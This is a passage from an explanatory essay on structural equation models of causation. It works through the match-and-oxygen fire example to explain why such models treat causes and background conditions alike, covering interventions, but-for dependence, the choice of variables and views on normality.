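# Why structural equation models treat causes and background conditions alike, and what this limits

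## What is a structural equation model, and what is a background condition?

A structural equation model, sometimes called a structural causal model, describes mathematically how the parts of a situation depend on one another. It has a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation that determines its value from theirs. The approach grew out of the American biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Computer scientists, econometricians, epidemiologists and philosophers have since contributed to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). Philosophers have applied the models to, among other things, the old problem of what it takes for one event to cause another.

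A stock example in that literature is a fire that starts when someone strikes a match in a room containing oxygen. If either the strike or the oxygen had been missing, there would have been no fire. But when asked what caused the fire, people name the match. Few would mention the oxygen, which they take for granted as part of the setting. A background condition, or enabler, is a factor like the oxygen that the effect needed but that people do not ordinarily call a cause.

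### The model of the fire

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, model the story with three variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. With small changes of wording they are:

- M is 1 if someone strikes the match and 0 if nobody does.
- O is 1 if there is oxygen in the room and 0 if there is none.
- F is 1 if there is a fire and 0 if there is not.

One equation connects them:

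F := M AND O

AND gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. (Halpern and Hitchcock write it as the minimum of M and O, which is equivalent for zeros and ones.) The equation written out in full is a table with four rows.

| M (match struck) | O (oxygen present) | F (fire) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row describes what happened, and the other three describe what would have happened had things been different. The second row, for example, means "if someone had struck the match and there had been no oxygen, there would have been no fire". Philosophers call such a statement a counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock read structural equations as sets of counterfactuals. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who gave the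 framework its modern form, instead thinks each equation describes a basic mechanism, here the one by which struck matches and oxygen yield flames, but the arithmetic is the same on either reading.

The sign ":=" works like an assignment in a computer program. The values of M and O on the right determine the value of F on the left, not the other way around. Suppose that nobody struck a match and there was no fire. If someone had struck a match with oxygen present, a fire would have started. It does not follow that if there had been a fire, someone would have struck a match, since faulty wiring might have caused the fire. An algebraic equation has no such direction, which is the main reason for writing the colon.

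The equation F := M AND O leaves out the fact that real matches sometimes fail to light and that a fire needs something to burn. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same worry about a model of a forest fire, and they treat the missing factors as built into the equation. Read this way, the equation is a claim about one room as it actually was, rather than a law about matches. The room contained a dry match and fuel, so striking the match in the presence of oxygen would start a fire.

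A modeller could have put oxygen among those assumptions too. The main example in the encyclopedia's entry on causal models is a gas grill, with variables for the gas supply, the knob, the igniter and the meat, but none for the air. The entry assumes enough oxygen to keep the flame going. A factor without a variable cannot come out as a cause of anything in the model. The fire model therefore includes a variable for oxygen, so that we can ask whether oxygen caused the fire.

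### Where the values come from

So far nothing in the model determines whether M and O are 0 or 1. The usual practice is to add variables for whatever lies behind them. Let U<sub>M</sub> stand for everything that settles whether someone strikes the match (the person's wish for a candle, say), and U<sub>O</sub> for everything that settles whether the room has oxygen. The full model is then:

- M := U<sub>M</sub>
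- O := U<sub>O</sub>
- F := M AND O

U<sub>M</sub> and U<sub>O</sub> are exogenous variables, meaning that their values come from outside the model, while M, O and F are endogenous, meaning that the equations determine their values. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. The fire model has four possible contexts. In the actual one, U<sub>M</sub> = 1 and U<sub>O</sub> = 1, so the equations give M = 1 and O = 1, and then F = 1. The fire model has no loops, meaning that no variable depends on itself through other variables. In any such model, a context determines the value of every variable.

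Many presentations drop the two outside variables and make M and O exogenous, which is simpler and gives the same values for F. Keeping the outside variables is safer when the topic is causation, because only endogenous variables can be causes under the definition that Halpern and Pearl propose in *Causes and Explanations*. They note that oxygen therefore cannot cause the fire if it appears only as an exogenous variable. A model with oxygen exogenous and the match endogenous would treat the two differently, but only because the modeller chose to set it up that way. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, a short paper on this example, places an unobserved factor behind each of the two, so that both are eligible to be causes.

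A drawing of the model has a dot for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. Without the outside variables the drawing is just this:

M → F ← O

The graph holds less information than the equations, because its arrows show which variables F depends on but not how F depends on them. If the room had contained two matches, either of which was enough to start the fire, a model with one variable for each match would also have two arrows meeting at F, but its equation would have OR in place of AND.

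### Intervening on the match

The models are useful mainly because one can change something in them and work out what follows. To intervene on a variable is to set it to a chosen value by replacing its equation, while every other equation stays as it is. Suppose we want to know what would have happened without the strike. We remove M := U<sub>M</sub> and put M := 0 in its place:

- M := 0
- O := U<sub>O</sub>
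- F := M AND O

The context has not changed, so U<sub>O</sub> and O are both still 1. F is therefore 0 AND 1, which is 0, so there is no fire.

U<sub>M</sub> is also still 1. Whatever inclined the person to strike the match is still in place, but the intervention overrides it, as if a gust of wind had carried the match off at the last moment. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that an intervention need not involve a human. Some independent process just has to fix the variable's value regardless of its usual causes. The philosopher David Lewis similarly imagined, for counterfactuals in general, a "small miracle" that makes the supposition true without changing the past.

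We can now intervene on the fire itself by replacing the equation for F with F := 0, as though a sprinkler had soaked everything in time. M and O both remain 1, because F appears in neither of their equations. Changes propagate only in the direction of the arrows, so preventing the fire does not undo the striking of the match. If F = M AND O were an algebraic equation, F = 0 would instead imply that either the strike or the oxygen was missing.

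### But-for dependence

Interventions let us calculate whether there would have been a fire without the match. An effect has but-for dependence on a factor if the effect would not have occurred without that factor. In a model, the actual value of a variable Y has but-for dependence on the actual value of a variable X if an intervention that sets X to some other value changes the value of Y. The idea is much older than these models. In 1748, David Hume described a cause as an object such that, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers call it the *sine qua non* test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

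The match passes the test, since setting M to 0 changed F from 1 to 0. To test the oxygen, we restore the equation for M and replace O := U<sub>O</sub> with O := 0. M is then 1, so F is 1 AND 0, which is 0. The fire therefore depends on the oxygen in the same way it depends on the match. Pearl calls the two "equally necessary".

Which factors the fire or its absence depends on is determined by the model together with its context, so the answer can change with the context. Suppose someone strikes the match in a room from which the air has been pumped out, so that U<sub>M</sub> = 1 and U<sub>O</sub> = 0. Nothing burns. The absence of fire depends on the absence of oxygen, because setting O to 1 would produce a fire. It does not depend on the strike, since F is 0 whatever M is. If the match is unstruck and the oxygen is also missing, the absence of fire depends on neither factor alone, because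 changing one leaves the other still lacking. The equation for F is the same in all these cases, but the starting row of the table differs.

The but-for test misses some causes. Halpern and Hitchcock repeat a case from the legal scholar Richard Wright in which Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Sharon's shot killed Victoria, though the poison would have killed her without it. Philosophers have devised more elaborate tests to handle backup causes like the poison. The fire story has no backup cause, so the but-for test is enough there.

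### This fire, and fires in general

"The strike caused the fire" is a claim about one strike and one fire, and philosophers call the relation it describes actual causation (also singular or token causation). "Striking matches causes fires" describes a tendency, which they call general, or type, causation. Either kind can hold without the other. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, but hitting balls into trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death even though nobody has ever drunk one. Our reluctance to call the oxygen a cause concerns actual causation. Everyone agrees that fires in general need oxygen, but people still don't say that the oxygen caused this one.

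The arrows in the fire model represent what the same entry calls influence, rather than general or actual causation. One variable influences another when the value of the second depends on the value of the first, as when how much someone waters a plant influences how tall it grows. Likewise, whether there is oxygen influences whether there is a fire. That leaves open whether the oxygen in the room caused the fire that broke out, even though the model already concerns a single case, with one match in one room at one time.

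In another example, from the entry on causal models, Billy and Suzy each hold a rock. Suzy throws hers and breaks a window, while Billy does not throw. The window would have broken if either had thrown, so the model has an arrow to the window from each of them. But Billy's holding on to his rock did not cause the window to break. Identifying actual causes therefore requires the variables' actual values and a further rule for what counts as a cause given those values and the equations. Halpern and Hitchcock use the same distinction to answer the objection that defining causation with causal models is circular. They reply that the equations encode what would happen under interventions, and that actual causation is a separate relation to be defined from that.

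### Causes and conditions in ordinary speech and in law

People often sort the things an effect needed into causes and conditions, mostly without noticing. A warehouse fire needs oxygen, but we wouldn't expect an investigator to report oxygen as the cause. Courts draw a similar distinction. The but-for test counts anything without which the harm would not have occurred, including the victim's presence and even the victim's birth, which is far more than anyone wants to hold responsible. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in a book on causation in the law, argued that the principles courts use to narrow the field come from ordinary causal judgment. Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes them as claiming that the everyday contrast between causes and "mere conditions" is the factual basis for the legal line. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, observes that judges often appeal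 to common sense when they decide such questions.

The model of the fire contains no such contrast. M and O both have the value 1, both appear in the equation for F, and F depends on each of them in the but-for sense. Someone can accept the whole model and still insist that the match caused the fire and the oxygen did not. Can a better test of actual causation recover that difference from the same equations, or does something have to be added to them, and if so, what are the drawbacks? The answer matters for more than fires, because researchers also use structural equation models to work out what an agent has an incentive to do and what it is responsible for.

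## What does a variable in such a model stand for?

The variable M in the fire model stands for *whether someone strikes the match*. It is 1 if someone does and 0 if nobody does. Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, observes that English names variables with phrases such as "when the bus arrives" and "how much the lizard weighs". Gallow's entry on the metaphysics of causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar examples, including "whether I catch the bus" and "when the game ends". Grammarians call such phrases interrogative clauses, or indirect questions. A variable corresponds to the question, and its values correspond to the possible answers. "Whether I catch the bus" has two answers, while "how much I weigh" has as many as there are weights a person might have.

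Formally, a variable is a family of propositions (things that can be true or false), no two of which can be true together. M consists of two propositions, that someone strikes the match at noon and that nobody does. The true one gives the variable's actual value. The philosopher Ned Hall defines variables this way in a draft of his paper *Structural Equations and Causation*, though he also restricts what the propositions may be about.

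This definition lets modellers stay out of the old argument over what kind of thing a cause is. Some philosophers think causes are events, others think they are facts, and there are rival theories of events. Gallow points out that a modeller can turn any of these views into a view about the values of variables. Jaegwon Kim, for example, takes an event to consist of an object, a property and the time at which the object has the property. On this view, the strike consists of the match, the property of being struck, and noon. The presence of oxygen can be described in the same way, with the room as the object and containing oxygen as the property. The new step is deciding which of these items to group together as alternative values of one variable.

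### Influence and causation

The arrows in the fire model represent influence. Gallow treats influence as a relation between variables, and causation as a relation between particular values of variables. English verbs reflect this difference. "Influences" and "affects" take an indirect question on each side, as in "how much novocaine a patient receives affects how much pain they will feel", while "caused" takes names of things that happened, as in "the drought caused the famine". People who would never say that the oxygen caused the fire can comfortably say that whether there was oxygen affected whether there was a fire.

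Influence does not depend on which answers are true, so whether there is oxygen influences whether there is a fire even in a room where nobody strikes a match. In theories of causation that use these models, one value can be a cause of another only if a chain of arrows, each representing influence, leads from the first variable to the second. The theories disagree about what else is required.

### What the numbers leave out

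Whether there is oxygen in the room and whether someone strikes the match are both yes-or-no questions, each with exactly one true answer. A modeller represents both as two-valued variables before writing the equation for the fire, so the equation treats the match and the oxygen alike.

The values 0 and 1 are only labels. Suppose we replace O with a variable V, for vacuum, that is 1 if the room is airless and 0 if it contains oxygen. The equation becomes

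F := M AND NOT V

and in the actual situation M is 1 and V is 0. The strike and the oxygen now have different numbers, but nothing about the room has changed, and the new model gives the same results as the old one for every intervention. Nor does 0 mean that a variable has no value. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, a two-part survey, is careful to separate the two. Every variable must have exactly one value at a time, and 0 is as good as any other.

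According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models, a variable's values may stand for whether an event took place, which of several rival events took place, what property something has, or how much of something there is. Modellers tend to write 1 when something happens and 0 when it doesn't, but this convention makes no difference to the mathematics, and many variables don't fit it. In the entry's gas grill model, pressing the igniter is an event, while the position of the knob is a state that might last all afternoon. Both are numbers in the equations, and only the modeller's key shows which one is an event and which is a state.

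Variables can also stand for absences. Philosophers who think of causes as events have trouble with these, because Anna's failure to water her plant does not seem to be an event. Some, such as David Armstrong, deny that absences cause anything. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, calls absences "bogus entities", but he thinks the proposition that something is absent is respectable, and that dependence needs only the proposition. A variable for whether Anna waters her plant can therefore take the value "no" as well as "yes". This treats events, standing states and absences alike. If the difference between them matters to what we call a cause, the modeller has to add it, as Gallow does by ranking some values as defaults and others as departures.

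### One theft, three questions

A single fact can answer several questions. In an example of Gallow's, Susan steals a bike from a shop. That fact gives the actual value of at least three variables:

- who steals the bike (Susan or Alex, say)
- what Susan steals (the bike or a canoe)
- what Susan does to the bike (steals it or buys it)

Suppose that the shop's security is so good that the police will arrest Susan whatever she steals. Whether her stealing the bike caused her arrest then depends on what the variable stands for. If it stands for what Susan steals, we change its value from the bike to the canoe, and the police still arrest her, so the arrest does not depend on the variable. If it stands for what Susan does to the bike, we change its value from stealing to buying, and the police do not arrest her. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose argument Gallow adapts, showed the contrast by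 stressing different words. "Susan's stealing *the bike* caused her to be arrested" sounds false, and "Susan's *stealing* the bike caused her to be arrested" sounds true.

The possible answers matter as well as the question. If "nothing" is a possible answer to "what Susan steals", her arrest does depend on that variable, because she would not have been arrested if she had stolen nothing.

Michael Strevens resists the conclusion that there are several causes here by saying that the two sentences are about explanation rather than causation. Jonathan Schaffer instead builds the alternatives into causation itself. He argues that a full causal claim has four parts: one thing *rather than* another caused one outcome *rather than* another. Susan's stealing the bike rather than buying it caused her to be under arrest rather than free, but her stealing the bike rather than the canoe did not. On this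 view the theft is one event, and the stress in the sentence only indicates which alternative is meant.

Contrasts are useful, but they do not distinguish the match as a cause from the oxygen as a background condition. The fire depended on someone striking the match rather than leaving it in the box, and it also depended on the room containing oxygen rather than a vacuum.

### Which questions are allowed

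Hall reports that Joseph Halpern thinks any family of incompatible propositions can be a variable. Hall disagrees, and requires the propositions to describe the state of one physical system or region of space, at a particular time or over a particular interval.

His counterexample has two isolated processes and a variable for "both or neither". To see how it works, suppose that someone in Oslo strikes a match and lights a candle, while someone in Lima presses a button and rings a bell. Nothing connects the two. Now define:

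- B is 1 if someone presses the button in Lima and 0 if nobody does.
- N is 1 if the press and the strike both happen or neither does, and 0 if exactly one of them happens.
- C is 1 if the candle in Oslo lights and 0 if it does not.

There is no variable for the strike, but B and N together settle whether it happened.

| B (button pressed) | N (both or neither) | What happens | C (candle lights) |
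|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | press and strike | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | press only | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | strike only | 1 |

The candle lights exactly when B and N are equal, so both appear on the right-hand side of the equation for C. The first row shows what actually happened. If we hold N at 1 and change B to 0, we move to the third row, where the candle stays dark. Modelers usually draw an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first can change the second while interventions hold all the others fixed. By that criterion, there should be an arrow from the button in Lima to the candle in Oslo, which is absurd.

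The trouble comes from N. If nobody presses the button, N can stay at 1 only if nobody strikes the match either, so holding N fixed tacitly changes what happens in Oslo. The plain but-for test gets this case right, because without the press N would have been 0 and the candle would still have lit. But the more elaborate tests that philosophers use for backup causes hold other variables fixed, so they can go wrong here.

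N is logically acceptable, since its two values exclude each other and each is compatible with either value of B. Hall's rule excludes N because N concerns two places at once. The rule seems well motivated, but it doesn't exclude oxygen. Whether a room contains oxygen at noon concerns one region of space at one time, as Hall requires. If anything, the presence of oxygen fits the rule better than the strike does, since the strike involves a match, a matchbox and a hand.

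### Whether, when and how

The variables in the fire model represent only whether something happens, which is sometimes too coarse. In a case that Lewis discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. So the time at which the bottle shatters depends on whether Suzy throws, even though whether it shatters does not.

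Lewis then widens the idea by counting differences in how the bottle shatters as well as when, and by varying the cause as well as the effect. Suzy might have thrown a little sooner, used a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle. Lewis calls each such variant an alteration of the event. One event influences another, in his sense, if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of the first would have led to alterations of the second, at least some of them different from one another. He sums this up as dependence of "how, when, and whether upon how, when, and whether". Small changes to Suzy's throw would have changed the shattering a good deal, while the same changes to Billy's would have made almost no difference, so her throw is much more of a cause than his.

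Lewis's idea of influence between events is close to Gallow's idea of influence between variables, since one can treat the alterations of an event as values of a single variable, as Christopher Hitchcock has suggested. A variable sometimes needs more than two values. Suppose a major and a sergeant both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers always obey the higher rank when orders conflict. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) point out in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that variables for whether each officer gives the order to march cannot express that rule, because they cannot represent a conflicting order. Each variable needs a third value for "some other order".

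Finer questions about the fire reveal one difference between the match and the oxygen, but they do not separate cause from condition. If the person had struck the match ten minutes later, the fire would have started ten minutes later, whereas it does not matter whether the air had been in the room for an hour or a week. But the amount of oxygen in the room affects how fiercely the fire burns, so both factors influence the fire in Lewis's sense. Lewis was not trying to distinguish causes from conditions, and Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, describes the notion of cause at issue as "non-discriminatory". Lewis's main worry was that his account counts too many things as causes. Eating dinner can slow the absorption of a poison and so alter the victim's death, and even a distant planet's gravity makes a minute difference to the path of Suzy's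 rock. He replied that we may ignore negligible differences, and that what remains is a matter of degree.

### Rules for choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock think the choice of variables is partly subjective. "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", they write. But once a modeller has chosen a set, the world determines which equations correctly describe the results of interventions. They recommend judging the choice of variables by whether the resulting model is inaccurate or misleading about those results.

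A model may need more than one variable to represent forest fires. For example, suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a forest fire if he goes. Let G be 1 if he goes camping and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 if there is a forest fire at any time and 0 otherwise. Then G := 1 − W, because a fire keeps him at home, and W := G, because his trip starts one. Together these give W = 1 − W, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Using separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June removes the contradiction.

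McDonald reports universal agreement on three requirements for variables. The values of one variable must exclude one another (exclusivity) and cover all the possibilities (exhaustivity). The values of different variables must be independent of one another, logically and otherwise (distinctness). Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate distinctness with Martha, who says "hello" loudly. A model should not have separate variables for whether she says "hello" and whether she says it loudly, because it would then allow an intervention that makes her say it loudly without saying it.

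Philosophers disagree about what counts as possible, and the answer can change what causes what. McDonald describes a lever that sends a train down the left or the right track, where the two tracks rejoin before the station. If there could only have been one train, a train on the left track excludes a train on the right, so the model should not have a separate variable for each track. In that model, pulling the lever is not a cause of the train's arrival, which matches most people's intuition. If there could have been a second train, the model can have both variables, and pulling the lever is a cause in it. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald concludes that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities.

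A variable can also stand for a question whose answers all presuppose something. Lewis accepts that a man's birth is a cause of his death, and thinks we seldom say so only because it is too obvious. Halpern and Hitchcock disagree, because when we ask why Jones died just before his eightieth birthday, we want to know why he died then rather than living on. Both alternatives presuppose that he was born. If he had never been born, a variable for whether he died then or lived on would have no value, so a model that contains it cannot count his birth as a cause. The fire model can count oxygen as a cause, because "whether there is a fire" has an answer in an airless room, namely no. It could not count oxygen if the variable stood for whether the fire started in the kitchen or the bedroom, since either answer presupposes a fire, and so oxygen.

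Beyond the three agreed requirements, McDonald finds only contested proposals. One is that a variable's values should represent intrinsic properties, which an object has in itself. This is meant to exclude odd properties such as a living person's being such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC, which would otherwise count as a cause of Plato's grief. But it would also exclude Xanthippe's becoming a widow when Socrates died, which could well have made her sad. Another proposal is that adding or removing a variable should not reverse a model's verdicts. Neither proposal counts against including the oxygen in a model, since containing oxygen is about as intrinsic a property as a room can have, and any instability would have to come from some other feature of the model.

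The proposal most likely to change how a model treats the oxygen is that models should represent only serious possibilities. Its supporters use it to explain why the Queen's failure to water someone's plants did not kill the plants. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that she might have watered them, so the model should have no variable for it. One could likewise say that an airless living room is not a serious possibility and remove O from the fire model. The model would then count the oxygen as neither a cause nor a background condition, because it would not represent the oxygen. McDonald notes that if we decide which possibilities are serious, then actual causation is not independent of us, although the influence between the variables still could be.

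## Why do the match and the oxygen enter the equation on the same terms?

If we swap M and O throughout the fire model, the equation F := M AND O becomes F := O AND M, which is the same equation because the order of the inputs to AND doesn't affect the result. If we also swap U<sub>M</sub> and U<sub>O</sub>, M := U<sub>M</sub> becomes O := U<sub>O</sub>, and vice versa. M and O both have the value 1, so the actual values stay the same too, and we end up with the model we started with.

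That is a small fact about a small model, but it limits every test of actual causation that takes only equations and actual values as its input. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose some test counts M = 1 as a cause of F = 1.
2. If the test ignores the names of variables, renaming them changes nothing in its results except the names. In the model with M and O swapped, the test therefore counts O = 1 as a cause of F = 1.
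3. The swapped model is the original model.
4. So in the original model the test counts O = 1 as a cause of F = 1.

If M = 1 does not qualify as a cause under the test, then by the same reasoning neither does O = 1. This reasoning does not depend on how the test works, so it also applies to tests that nobody has thought of yet.

A test has to ignore the names of variables, because a modeller could have called the strike S or X, and a test whose result changed with the letter would be useless. We know that M concerns a match only from the key that comes with the model, and the key is not part of the test's input. Replacing O with V, which is 1 when the room is airless, doesn't help to tell the two factors apart either. If we swap M and V in F := M AND NOT V and exchange their values 0 and 1, the equation stays the same. A test that picked out the match because M is 1 while V is 0 would pick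 out both factors if we went back to using O, since M and O are both 1.

The argument shows only that the strike and the oxygen get the same verdict. Both could fail to count as causes, for example under a test that requires a cause to be enough for the effect whatever values the other variables take. Equal treatment is also not always a defect. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* uses an equation of the same form for two arsonists whose matches are both needed to burn down a forest, and most people would want to blame both arsonists.

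### Larger models

Most models are larger than this one, and a larger model may lack the exact symmetry. Suppose the person reached for a match because of a power cut. We can add a variable P that is 1 if the power is out, with the equation M := P. Swapping M and O now gives a different model, in which a power cut supplies the room with oxygen. A test that ignores names could tell the two factors apart here, for example by picking out only factors that depend on another endogenous variable. But this would be a poor test, because the oxygen has a history too. Somebody may have aired the room that morning, and if the modeller had included that instead of the power cut, the test would have picked out the oxygen.

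Other additions break the symmetry in more interesting ways. Striking the match heats its head, so the model could include a variable for heat between M and F, with no corresponding variable between O and F. One could also assign probabilities to U<sub>M</sub> and U<sub>O</sub>, as Pearl does to compare how likely each factor is to be sufficient for a fire.

None of this changes the but-for dependence of F on O. In every one of these models, if we set O to 0 and leave the other equations alone, F becomes 0. Many theories treat such dependence as enough for causation. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) held that if two events both occurred, and the second would not have occurred without the first, then the first is a cause of the second. He rejected only the converse, since an effect can have a cause it did not depend on. Lewis confined his theory to events but added that events are not the only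 things that can cause or be caused, so this restriction does not rule out the oxygen's presence as a cause, even if it is a state rather than an event.

In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald describes but-for dependence under interventions as the core of all existing tests for causation that use structural equation models. The usual amendments, made to handle backup causes, add causes to the list, so they do not remove the oxygen. Some philosophers also amend the test to consider which values are normal. This can remove the oxygen, but the information about what is normal comes from outside the equations.

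A test for causation can avoid this result by requiring more than dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Jerrold Aronson in which someone releases a catch holding back a stretched spring, and a weight attached to the spring accelerates. Aronson thought that the release merely enabled the acceleration, because it transferred nothing to the weight. This distinction between causing and enabling doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it doesn't seem to separate the match from the oxygen. The match heats the fuel and the oxygen combines with it, so both count as causes if a cause has to contribute something physical to the effect.

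### Causes and effect modifiers

Epidemiologists use the term "effect modifier" for a factor that alters how strongly something else produces an outcome. Pearl expects them to put oxygen in this class, along with humidity, atmospheric pressure and wind, all of which they would think of as helping or hindering a fire. He notes that a chemist might say the opposite. Fire is oxidation, so oxygen is the active agent, and striking a match merely raises the temperature in one spot, which lets the process start. Pearl finds "total symmetry" in the equation, so it supports neither view.

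Pearl makes the same point about Kenneth Rothman's "causal pies", a diagram that many epidemiologists use. Each pie is a set of factors that together suffice for the outcome, and each slice is one factor. The pie for the fire has two slices, match and oxygen, both labeled "sufficient cause component". The diagram therefore doesn't show the distinction that epidemiologists draw between the two in conversation.

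He also calls a factor a "producer" of an outcome if, in at least one context, the outcome occurs with the factor and does not occur without it. The match is a producer of fire because some contexts contain oxygen, and the oxygen is a producer of fire because some contexts contain a struck match. The model therefore has a place for enabling, but each factor enables the other, and which one we call the enabler depends on which one we chose to vary.

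Pearl thinks the epidemiologists' usage reflects both how common each factor is, which his probability calculation takes into account, and whether anyone can manipulate it. Leaving a match in its box is easier than pumping the air out of a house. But the equations don't show how easy a factor is to manipulate either, since replacing O := U<sub>O</sub> with O := 0 takes one line, as it does for M. Pearl regards this as a merit. Some statisticians doubt that a factor nobody could manipulate, such as a person's sex or race, can be a cause at all, and he replies that by their standard we couldn't even ask whether the oxygen caused the fire. In his view a model gives an effect modifier every property it gives a manipulated variable, because the two are "not marked differently in the model".

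### Taking the oxygen for granted

Halpern and Pearl's definition allows only endogenous variables to be causes, so a modeller can prevent the oxygen from counting as a cause by making it exogenous or leaving it out. *Causes and Explanations* illustrates this with a model of burning wood. One variable represents whether someone lights a match, and an exogenous variable represents whether the wood is dry. According to the equation, the wood burns if the match is lit and the wood is dry. This is correct only if there is enough oxygen, which the modeller assumes. In this model the match can be a cause of the burning, but the dryness and the oxygen cannot.

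They add that a modeller analysing fires on Mount Everest might want an explicit variable for oxygen, and that the presence of enough oxygen "might well be a cause" there. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, also mentions that fires start less easily on high mountains, though he takes the oxygen as given in his model of a forest fire.

A campfire on Everest and one in a valley both need a lit match, dry wood and oxygen, so a modeller who wrote down every factor would arrive at the same equation for both. But only people in the valley can count on having enough oxygen. The modeller knows this before building the model and uses it to decide whether to put oxygen among the possible causes or in the background. If the definition then counts oxygen as a cause on Everest but not in the valley, that is because the modeller had already made the distinction.

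The same device would exclude the match. A factory might test matches by striking them all day in a chamber without oxygen, until one day the seal fails and a fire starts. A modeller could take the striking for granted, make M exogenous and keep O endogenous. Of the two, only the oxygen could then be a cause of the fire. The factory's managers would probably agree, but their judgment would not come from the model.

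A background condition cannot be defined simply as an exogenous variable on which the effect depends. Halpern and Pearl say that exogenous variables to some extent encode the background situation, but they use them for other things as well. In their story of the two arsonists, an exogenous variable determines the motivation and state of mind of each man. The fire depends on those motives, but they are not background conditions like the oxygen. A variable can be exogenous because people take it for granted or just because the modeller chose not to trace its causes, and the model does not distinguish the two cases.

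Evidence about interventions won't settle where the oxygen belongs either. A model with O endogenous and a model that leaves O out both correctly predict that there would have been no fire without the strike. The smaller model makes no prediction about removing the oxygen, but none of its predictions are false. Two people could therefore agree about the result of every experiment on the match and still choose different models.

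Halpern and Pearl accept that their definition yields only claims of the form "this caused that, in this model", and they describe this dependence on the model as a feature. They argue that it moves the dispute to which model better represents the aspects of the world that people care about, and they think that informal and legal arguments are often about that anyway. This seems right about many arguments. For example, an insurer and a warehouse owner may well disagree about whether to take a working sprinkler system for granted. But their defence is less help to someone who thinks that the match caused the fire and the oxygen did not, whatever the model.

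Most philosophers who use these models do want claims of that unqualified kind. McDonald explains that they usually get them by a rule on which one thing counts as a cause of another if it is one in at least one apt model, where an apt model must at least be accurate. Under this rule, leaving the oxygen out of one model doesn't stop it from counting as a cause, because another accurate model includes it and the fire depends on it there. To exclude the oxygen, a philosopher would have to argue that no model with a variable for it is apt.

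### Is anything missing?

The model may be complete as it stands. On a traditional view, the oxygen is a cause of the fire in the same sense as the match, and people who name only the match are choosing what to mention. John Stuart Mill held this view in *A System of Logic* (1843), where one section is headed "The cause of a phenomenon is the assemblage of its conditions". On his account, the match and the oxygen are each only part of the cause, and calling the match "the" cause names just one part.

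Lewis observed that we single out causes because they are abnormal, under human control, or good or bad, or simply because we want to talk about them. He called these "principles of invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about them. His theory was meant to explain what makes something a cause in the first place, before anyone picks out one cause to mention. He did not claim that our selections follow no pattern, and in a footnote he recommended another philosopher's account of them.

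The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the traditional view with scientists from Venus, whose atmosphere has no oxygen. They might find it natural to say that the oxygen caused the fire. On this view, neither they nor we would be mistaken. They and we find different factors worth mentioning because we have different expectations about the world.

One complaint is that this view lets in far too much. Baltimore (2011), in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, reports that the philosopher Peter Menzies called it "the problem of profligate causation". Lewis's theory counts not only the oxygen as a cause of the fire but also a great many absences, such as the absence of a rainstorm through the roof. I doubt

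 that this complaint is decisive, because a defender of Lewis can say that all these things are causes and that most of them are too boring to mention. It does show that the broad notion is not the one people use when they ask an investigator what caused a fire.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that the everyday notion of a cause has its own principles. They held that a background condition is normal in the circumstances, while a cause is either abnormal or a voluntary human act. Striking the match is both voluntary and abnormal for the room, and the presence of oxygen is neither. By their criteria, oxygen is also a cause when its presence is abnormal, such as when it leaks into part of a laboratory that staff keep free of oxygen for an experiment and a fire follows.

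Summers argues that work in experimental psychology supports both criteria, abnormality and choice, as descriptions of how people judge. The criteria also make selection far more orderly than picking "whatever we want to talk about", since two strangers who both know the laboratory's routine should agree on whether the leak counts as a cause.

Experiments can show that people's judgements have a pattern, which Lewis could accept, but this doesn't settle whether the line between causes and background conditions is a matter of fact, as Lipton reports Hart and Honoré claiming. Abnormality also needs a standard of comparison. Oxygen is normal for a living room but abnormal for that part of the laboratory and for Venus. Once we choose a standard, it is a plain fact whether the oxygen meets it, but the facts about the fire don't determine which standard to choose. People create some of these standards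 themselves. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, Abigail goes on holiday and her neighbour Byron promises to water her plant. Neither he nor another neighbour, Chris, waters it, and it dies. People readily say that Byron's failure caused the death but are reluctant to say the same of Chris's, though the only relevant difference seems to be the promise. Byron's promise is a fact about the world, but it made no difference to how dry the soil became.

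This case still fits the traditional view that both failures are causes and we mention the one that broke a promise. Some philosophers want to put normality into the definition of causation itself, partly because stories with matching equations can differ in whether we see any causation in them.

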